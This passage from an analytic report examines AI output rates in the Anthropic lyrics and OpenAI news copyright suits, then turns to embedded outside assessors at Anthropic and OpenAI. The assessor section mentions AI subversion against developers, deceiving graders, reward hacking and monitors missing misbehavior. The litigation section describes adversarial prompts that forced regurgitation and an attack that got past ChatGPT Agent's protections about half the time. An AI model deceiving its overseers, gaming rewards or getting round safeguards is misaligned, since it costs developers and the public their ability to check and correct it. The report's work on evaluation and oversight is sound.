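The publishers' main argument doesn't depend on a rate. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in March, they asked District Judge Eumi Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed their copyrights. They rely on their own investigation, in which they say Claude produced verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs when asked directly. They argue that supplying copies to a copyright owner's investigator is itself infringement. If Lee agrees, one copy of each song's lyrics could be enough, however many attempts it took to get it.

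Anthropic responded in April that training on lyrics is "fair use", a legal defense that permits some copying without a license. On Claude's outputs, it argued that the person who types the prompt is the one who infringes, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the examples, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic also said the publishers had dropped their claims that it was liable for its users' infringement. How often real users request lyrics may still matter to fair use, since one factor is whether Claude's outputs harm the market for the originals.

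Both sides filed fuller public versions of their motions in September. PayAuthors summarized both motions, the publishers' in *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), and neither summary gives a rate from the 5 million records. Any such rate would be out of date for Claude today. The sample ends in March 2024, and in January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain its guardrails, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*.

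Lee heard arguments for a full day on October 21, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she appeared open to Anthropic's defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which Claude assembles from existing ones, might be fair use. She ended the hearing without a ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. If she decides that mash-ups are lawful, they would no longer count as infringing outputs, and a rate calculated from the same 5 million records would fall.

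## News articles in ChatGPT: a sample of 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, accusing it of copying millions of articles to train its models. Twelve days later, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that regurgitation was "a rare bug". The Times and its fellow publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs in court, have since quoted that phrase against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The other publishers are the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. A federal court in New York is handling their cases together with similar ones from book authors.

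In September 2026, OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which asks for a ruling without a trial, reported that the company's expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles. He found 24 instances of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%. In a brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) gives a rate of at most 0.00007% for books, based on 14 instances in the same conversations.

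Both divisions are correct. At the rate for news, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances. The publishers say OpenAI has put tens of billions of conversations into compressed storage, so a bug this rare could still have happened many thousands of times.

### What the experts counted

A count of 24 has a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 36, which puts the rate between 0.00008% and 0.00018%. The publishers had originally asked for 120 million conversations, which at the same rate would have contained about 144 instances, with an interval of 121 to 170. The extra precision would hardly have affected the argument, because 0.00008% and 0.00018% are both tiny. The dispute is about which conversations were in the sample, what counted as copying and which total OpenAI divided the count by.

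OpenAI also reports rates from the publishers' own experts, which it calls "similarly minute". The last two columns below are calculated from those rates. The 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs, nearly five per conversation, so an expert could have calculated a rate per conversation or per output.

| Experts for | Rate, according to OpenAI | Instances, if divided by 20 million conversations | Instances, if divided by 95 million outputs |
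|---|---|---|---|
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 | 105 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 19 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 8 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2 |

A single instance in 20 million conversations would be a rate of 0.000005%, more than double the rate for The Intercept, so at least the two lowest rates must have a larger denominator. That denominator could be the number of outputs, or of conversations in a larger set that OpenAI handed over later. If the Times's experts also divided by outputs, they found about 105 instances, more than four times as many as OpenAI's expert found for all the publishers. If they divided by conversations, they found 22, and the two sides nearly agree.

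Each publisher's expert presumably searched only for that publisher's articles. The four rates therefore estimate different quantities, and The Intercept's lower rate may reflect a smaller archive.

Where OpenAI reports the 24 instances, it refers to a separate statement of facts and doesn't give the minimum number of consecutive words that its expert counted as a copy. This minimum could easily change the result. The longest word-for-word copies that OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words, so the 60-word minimum in GitHub's 2021 study of Copilot would have produced a rate of zero. A ten-word minimum would have counted more matches, including stock phrases and quotations that had appeared in dozens of newspapers.

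OpenAI reports that 12 of the 14 passages copied from books were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. It adds that no passage was more than 0.017% of its book, which is hard to reconcile with the 122-word passage. That book would need to have about 720,000 words, while OpenAI's own figures put *A Game of Thrones* at about 306,000. If the right figure is 0.17%, the book would have about 72,000 words, an ordinary length for a novel, so a decimal point may have been misplaced, though the copied share is tiny in either case.

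### All conversations, or the ones about news

Most people use ChatGPT for something other than getting newspaper articles. The 20 million conversations include their requests for recipes and cover letters, which gave ChatGPT little opportunity to copy the Times. The table shows how the rate would change if OpenAI divided by the number of conversations in a narrower group. The shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that all 24 instances occurred within each group.

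| Conversations in the denominator | Share of all conversations | Number | Rate with 24 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20 million | 0.00012% |
| About the news | 1% | 200,000 | 0.012% |
| About a particular article | 0.05% | 10,000 | 0.24% |
| Asking for an article's text | 0.005% | 1,000 | 2.4% |

OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old news articles, and that it trains its models to refuse such requests. Either could explain the low overall rate, so that rate doesn't show that the safeguards work. The model might comply with a large share of these requests but receive very few of them. Only a rate like the one in the bottom row could distinguish the two explanations.

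The overall rate is relevant to one of OpenAI's legal arguments, that training on the articles was fair use. Fair use depends partly on harm to the market for the originals. If very few users receive copied text, for whatever reason, the copies can't have drawn many readers away from the publishers. The rate is less relevant to whether ChatGPT can replace a subscription for someone who tries to use it that way.

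OpenAI could have made its rate look lower. Dividing 24 by 95 million outputs gives about 0.000025%, roughly a fifth of the published figure.

### Near-copies, summaries and retrieved articles

OpenAI reports only "verbatim" copying for news, but counts "verbatim or near-verbatim" copying for books. The difference could matter because a strict word-for-word search easily misses copying with small changes. If ChatGPT reproduces 43 words of an article but changes the 22nd, the longest exact matches are 21 words each, and a search with a 25-word minimum finds nothing.

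The publishers also complain about close summaries. OpenAI answers that nobody owns facts, and it cites an earlier ruling in which the court rejected a claim based on summaries that shared only facts with the articles. If OpenAI is right about the law, such summaries don't belong in a count of infringing outputs. They may still hurt a newspaper's business, because a reader who gets the main points from ChatGPT has less reason to visit its site.

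Retrieved articles raise a similar problem, because ChatGPT might base an answer on them but write it entirely in its own words. Such an answer wouldn't be among the 24. ChatGPT can search the web during a conversation and read parts of the pages it finds. OpenAI calls this feature Browse, and the general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. When ChatGPT bases an answer on their articles in this way, the publishers call it "grounding".

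OpenAI replies that Browse only extracts facts, that users never see the excerpts it reads, and that the model limits how many words it takes from any one source. It also says that over 96% of the infringing copies the publishers attribute to Browse were just Bing search results with a short snippet of the page. But OpenAI doesn't give the total, so the remaining roughly 4% could be 40 copies out of 1,000 or 400,000 out of 10 million.

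OpenAI's expert searched for works named in the lawsuit, and most of the Times articles among them are old. More than 95% were published before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two thirds before 1981. The count of 24 would therefore also miss any copying of a recent article that isn't in the lawsuit. OpenAI argues that the articles are "old news" whose sales ChatGPT could hardly damage. That is reasonable for those articles, but their age also makes the 0.00012% a poor guide to how often ChatGPT copies recent news.

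### Attempts to force copying

Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 works, chosen at random from those in the lawsuit, and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. Each work accounted for about 96 of these outputs, so they aren't 68,000 independent tests. By the rule of three, finding no regurgitation for 710 works is compatible with up to 0.4% of all the works in the lawsuit being vulnerable to prompts like these. The publishers are suing over millions of articles, so thousands could be vulnerable.

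He then used "adversarial" prompts on 19 works, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets. More than 9,400 prompts recovered an average of 2.3% of each work. Nineteen works are too few to show how common vulnerable articles are, because even if one article in 40 were vulnerable, a random selection of 19 would contain none about 62% of the time.

The publishers' experts made a far larger effort, using more than 250 million prompts, models unavailable to the public, and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't change. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they targeted, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those, or 44 words of a 1,000-word article. But the average could be this low even if a few copies were nearly complete. If the experts had recovered 2% of the text of each of 97 articles and 80% of each of three others, the average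 would be 4.3%.

OpenAI describes these methods as extreme, and they don't show what ordinary users see. They are better evidence of whether the models have memorized articles, which a search of user conversations can't establish if few users ask for articles. The same is true of the paper's test on books, in which the longest passage produced by more than 5.3 million prompts was 1,899 consecutive words from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the novel, though it amounts to several pages.

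### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

The publishers wanted 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected, partly because of the engineering work required, and proposed 20 million. The publishers accepted this as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more. The sample size was therefore negotiated, whereas a judge set the size of the sample of 5 million Claude records with a margin of error in mind.

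The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. The sample therefore covers only conversations that consumers kept, and applying OpenAI's rate to the excluded conversations requires assuming that they resemble the rest. The rate also doesn't cover companies' use of OpenAI's models through its API. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all records of that use.

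After agreeing on the number, the two sides fought over whether OpenAI had to hand over all 20 million conversations. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand them over after removing details that could identify users. In a protest letter quoted on Willison's (2025) blog, OpenAI compared the order to letting people who sue Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. In a further letter, OpenAI (2025) asked the court to let the parties discuss narrowing the logs to relevant ones, and warned that handing them over before it had finished removing personal details would make the privacy risk much worse. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

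On November 24 OpenAI took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein. In an updated brief that December, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He pointed to the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations.

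OpenAI had some reason for concern, because people discuss illnesses and marriages with ChatGPT, and someone might recognize them even without their names. But if OpenAI had handed over only the relevant conversations, its rate would have been much harder to check. OpenAI would have decided what was relevant, and the publishers couldn't have looked for copies that its selection had missed. They would also have had to rely on OpenAI's count of the conversations left out.

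### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. OpenAI called the redactions "intentionally robust", but Wang called them "mind boggling" and told the company it had made the data "unusable". On January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say many remain, including some that cover the publishers' own names and web addresses.

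Redaction can lower the measured rate of copying because news articles contain many names. Suppose ChatGPT copied 40 words from an article and the redaction tool removed a name in the middle. That would leave two runs of about 20 words, and a search with a 25-word minimum would miss both. If this happened to half of the copied passages, a search that found 24 would have missed another 24. Removing web addresses could also hide links showing that ChatGPT had relied on a publisher's article.

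It's unclear whether any of this affected the 24, because OpenAI's summary of the result leaves out which version of the conversations its expert searched. Someone could measure the effect by planting known passages in test conversations before redaction.

### The publishers' request for sanctions

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to find that ChatGPT's records contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and grounding, or would have if OpenAI had kept and produced them properly. They also want the judge to tell the jury about that finding. Because of OpenAI's conduct in the case, the jury would then have to accept that copying was common, whatever the count. The publishers still want to use examples from the sample themselves.

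Their accusations are unproven. In its general response, filed in August, OpenAI said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused the publishers of mischaracterizing events and of basing their request for sanctions on practices that are routine in heavily contested cases.

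The most serious accusation is that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting them after Wang ordered it to stop. In January 2025 she had refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. Wang (2025) recalls in *Order* that she asked then whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. That May she ordered it to keep all output records it would otherwise delete from then on. OpenAI had told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' content. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the demand to keep users' chats "inappropriate" and promised to fight anything that compromised their privacy. Those privacy concerns wouldn't excuse disobeying the order.

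The publishers also accuse OpenAI of replacing more than a million of the chosen conversations, or 5%, because it had deleted them before producing the sample, and another 731,402 because of what it called a "processing error". They put the total at 10%, or more than two million, but those two figures add up to about 1.73 million, or 8.7%, unless the first is well over a million.

The publishers also allege that the deletions and substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages. The public version of their motion blacks out the share that remained and most of the explanation of the processing error, so outsiders can't judge how large the shortage was. OpenAI's defense of Browse in its September brief is about whether using the articles was lawful and doesn't address whether the sample contains enough of these conversations.

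The last accusation is that OpenAI hid its ability to search conversations. In May 2025 the company told the court that it would have to design a custom system to search a large set of them for particular content. According to the publishers, its witness Vincent Monaco testified in April 2026 that OpenAI could already search such sets. OpenAI had also assembled two sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and removed the users' identifying details. Some of this work belonged to an internal effort called Project Giraffe. OpenAI had told the court that Giraffe's analysis was "trying to answer a different question", though a closely related one.

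OpenAI's statements might have been narrowly accurate, since searching 78 million prepared conversations is a much smaller job than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But the publishers say they accepted a smaller sample because they believed OpenAI couldn't readily search its records, and they could have bargained differently had they known about the tools. Wang has also criticized OpenAI over Monaco's testimony. In March 2026 she found that he was poorly prepared for his first deposition and that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

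### When missing conversations change the rate

Deleting conversations biases the measured rate only if the deleted conversations contain copied articles more or less often than the others. If OpenAI deleted half of them at random, the rest would still contain copied articles at the same rate. If the rates do differ, the true rate is the average of the rates for deleted and remaining conversations, weighted by each group's share of the total, as with a mix of risky and ordinary prompts.

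The table applies that weighting to OpenAI's 0.00012%. The first row uses the share of the sample that OpenAI substituted. The second row uses an invented share for all the temporary and deleted chats outside the sampling frame, because the real percentages are blacked out in the publishers' motion.

| Share missing | Missing chats have the same rate | 10 times the rate | 100 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
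| 8.7% | 0.00012% | 0.00021% | 0.0012% |
| 30% | 0.00012% | 0.00044% | 0.0037% |

At the rate OpenAI reported, the 1.73 million conversations it replaced would have contained about two instances of copying. Even if they had contained 20, the total would have risen only from 24 to roughly 44. The substitutions alone probably don't change the conclusion that copying is rare, at least for word-for-word copying.

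Deleted chats could matter more, because users chose which ones to delete. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the text of a paywalled article might use a temporary chat or delete the conversation afterwards. But people also delete chats about their health or their boss, which are unlikely to contain news articles. If most deleted chats are of that kind, leaving them out makes the measured rate slightly too high. OpenAI, by contrast, probably chose which older conversations to compress based on their age, not their content.

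OpenAI keeps conversations, including those that users have marked for deletion, in searchable tables for about 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. It searched these tables for a sampling exercise that Wang ordered to investigate the lost evidence. Comparing deleted and kept chats from the same 30 days would be a good way to find out whether they differ. The publishers describe the result of the exercise in their motion, but it is redacted in the public version.

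If all the copying took place in retrieval conversations, and the sample had only half as many of them as it should, the sample's overall rate of copying would be half the true rate. Such a shortage would weaken the publishers' case about grounding more, because that case depends entirely on retrieval conversations. The sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations that Monaco described contain no retrieval conversations.

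### Logs from before the filter

OpenAI's safeguards against regurgitation changed during the two years that the sample covers. The company removes repeated passages from its training data, because models are more likely to memorize text they see many times. It also adjusts training to discourage memorization and teaches the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It checks outputs with a "bloom filter", a compact way of testing whether text is on a list. OpenAI's staff ran tests to find the passages the models were most likely to reproduce, and put them on the list. The filter reliably recognizes exact matches to these passages, but it isn't designed to catch anything else.

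A single rate for two years is therefore an average over several versions of the product. Suppose 20 of the 24 instances came from the first 5 million conversations and the other four from the last 15 million. The rate would have been 0.0004% in the early period and about 0.00003% in the later one. OpenAI could cite the drop as proof that its safeguards work. The publishers could reply that the early rate is a better measure of what the models do without those safeguards.

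In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and to agree with the publishers on how to protect users' privacy. All 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had objected that the two sets were "non-representative, incomplete sources of user data". According to the publishers, OpenAI said two months after the order that the larger set had been available for them to inspect since April 2025.

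The figures for books allow a first comparison with these older conversations. OpenAI reports that the authors' side found 31 instances of copying in 108 million conversations, a rate of 0.00003%. The 108 million appear to be the original 20 million plus the 88 million from before the filter. At the rate OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million, the 88 million alone should have contained about 62 instances. One would expect more copying before the filter, but the older conversations contained at most 31 of the reported instances, half that number.

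The filter may still have helped. The authors' side may have used a stricter definition of copying, or missed more cases. People may also have asked about books less often in ChatGPT's first months, and the filter's list may have contained few passages from these particular books. To estimate the effect of the safeguards, a single expert would need to apply the same matching rule to conversations from before and after each change, and compare only those in which users asked for similar things. Even then, other changes to the model could explain some of the difference.

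OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 instances on October 23, 2026, in a brief opposing the publishers' own request for a ruling on training. The court had not ruled on these arguments by the next day, when PayAuthors published *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

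## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The news publishers needed court orders to examine ChatGPT conversations. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let some outside assessors work inside the companies, with access to internal records and unreleased models. These "embedded" assessors mostly study whether models might act against their developers' wishes and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than harmful, copied and false answers to ordinary users. But they have already corrected or qualified some of Anthropic's figures, and their terms of access affect which rates they could check.

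### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions.

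Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them report their conclusions.

METR published its first large assessment with high access on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. Someone checking how often Claude gives users harmful answers would need different data, starting with a sample of users' conversations.

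### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on its own subject. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims by OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

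The claim about internal use amounts to a reported rate of zero. Apollo could disprove it with a single example but would need a large sample to support it. By the rule of three, if Apollo checked 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If its method caught only half of all attempts, the rate could be as high as 0.06%.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR will set its own priorities within it. METR will be able to sample versions of the model from different stages of training and read records of its behavior, including those from OpenAI's monitors. It will also look for failures that the monitors may have missed. This could show what share of misbehavior the monitors catch.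 OpenAI left out that kind of figure when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress.

Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the review in detail, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

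| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | METR reviews claims in Anthropic's risk reports and makes estimates of its own | The two agreed on a review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| What the assessor sees | Internal tools and data, staff, and a private version of the risk report | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and safety documents |
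| Users' conversations | Not among the data reported for the November assessment | Not among the agreed materials |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who controls publication | METR, though Anthropic can redact non-public information | Transluce, though OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

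Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

### Which rates they could check

Transluce seems well placed to check the rates in OpenAI's internal alignment tests. If OpenAI reported that a model deceived its graders in 1% of test runs, Transluce could recount the cases from the transcripts, provided OpenAI had included that test. It can also run some of its own tests on the available models and question whether OpenAI's tests measure deception.

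The ban on publishing results about internal-only models limits what the public could learn from this. Suppose Transluce found that the true rate for an unreleased model was 5% instead of 1%. It could tell OpenAI, and the board committee that oversees the company's safety work would receive the unredacted findings. Transluce could not publish this finding, though it could publish a similar one about a released model.

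To check a rate in ordinary use, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.0027% of GPT-5.4's outputs would break its mental health policy, an assessor would need the ChatGPT conversations behind it or a new sample of them. The pilots at OpenAI focus on training and internal use. With the materials in Transluce's agreement, an assessor could comment on OpenAI's method for estimating such a rate but couldn't recalculate the rate or measure it again.

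METR has had a similar role in some of its work with Anthropic. In its 2025 review of the company's report on sabotage by AI, METR used unredacted documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with employees. A reviewer can expose a bad argument this way but still depends on the developer's evidence.

Assessors can also run their own tests without working inside the company. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through the API. It solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR based this partly on a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

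### A missing answer in a staff survey

METR (2026) found a simple counting error in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, where Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. The survey covered how Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6. It was part of the evidence Anthropic used to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model or a weaker one automating research.

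Suppose 20 employees receive a yes-or-no question, 19 answer no and one leaves it blank. If a developer reports 20 noes, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar employees who would say yes is about 14%. Counting only the 19 answers raises it to 15%. If the missing answer would have been yes, the limit is 22%. Counting the blank as a no is a mistake that matters, but a survey this small leaves a lot of uncertainty even when everyone answers.

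METR also objected to the size of Anthropic's survey, the wording of its questions and the limited choice of answers. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. But METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It published reviews of both the original report and the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

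### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In November, METR qualified a more prominent figure, Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

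METR used the private numbers to calculate the speedup suggested by one of the company's leading indicators, and got a factor of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was therefore true of that indicator, but a reader could easily have imagined a speedup of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives METR's results as Bot Mutiny reports them.

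| METR's analysis | Rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The choice of analysis affects the result at least as much as chance does. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

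METR's factor covers every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's statement was about the effect of AI. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have multiplied the rate by about 1.8. That would fit Anthropic's public wording, but the uncertainty is far too large to tell whether the true figure is above or below two.

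In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in that report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions,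 except where it noted otherwise.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, according to the copy of OpenAI's findings on Longterm Wiki. This reduces one source of bias, because a company has less reason to choose tests that make a rival's models look good than its own.

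The results still depended on the tests. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, explained that it put models in difficult, simulated situations, often over many turns, and did not study "ordinary use cases". Failure rates from such tests could be far higher than those users experience. OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude in the exercise, which is some evidence that a company's tests don't automatically favor its own models.

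Rival developers may also disagree about what counts as a good answer, as they probably do about the hacking requests in xAI's test of Grok 4.6. If each developer ran the other's test on both companies' models, readers could see how much of any difference in their results came from the choice of test.

### Government testers

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, have also tested OpenAI's safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The US testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the summary *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

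If the attempts were independent, an attacker who could repeat that attack four times would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. A developer that had tested only older attacks could have reported a rate near zero the day before the finding. The finding disproved any claim that the protections were reliable, but it didn't measure how often attackers succeed in practice. The 50% success rate was also out of date after the fix.

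The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It worked on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 at a weekly pace, with access to non-public tools. This testing helps a developer find and fix weaknesses, but it doesn't confirm the numbers in a system card. The institute's later counts of cheating in its hacking exercises are closer to an independent measurement of a rate, although it used its own tasks and definition of cheating.

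### Can the developer choose its own assessor?

Both companies chose their assessors. OpenAI must also approve individual Transluce staff members, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. The risk is that a developer will pick assessors who ask easier questions, or give demanding assessors less access.

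OpenAI decides what access Transluce gets, but Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is a weaker substitute for an audit.

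Payment creates a similar problem at Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluations directly. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture published a high failure rate for Claude, it would be criticizing both a client and software that it uses itself.

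Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. METR and Transluce avoid the problem by taking no money from the developers they assess, though they still depend on those developers for access.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants.

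Anthropic addresses evaluators' independence in part through its criteria for choosing them, under which they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The criteria don't cover friendships or an evaluator's fear of losing access. Bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has cited as a precedent, don't need a bank's permission to return.

METR's published work is some evidence that it will criticize Anthropic anyway. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate and disputed the emphasis of the August one. In both cases it agreed that the risk was low and explained why. This is consistent with its criticism, since a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor, though a skeptic might see the agreement as deference. The harder test will come when METR believes that a model is too dangerous and Anthropic disagrees.

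The staffing objection is hard to dismiss, because two and a half full-time people can examine one question in eleven weeks but could hardly check every rate in a system card. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

### What the public can't see

Confidentiality can hide an assessor's mistakes as well as a developer's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on assessors' private judgment. Companies don't yet make standardized, clearly testable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She wants the evidence to be public so that others can develop better standards.

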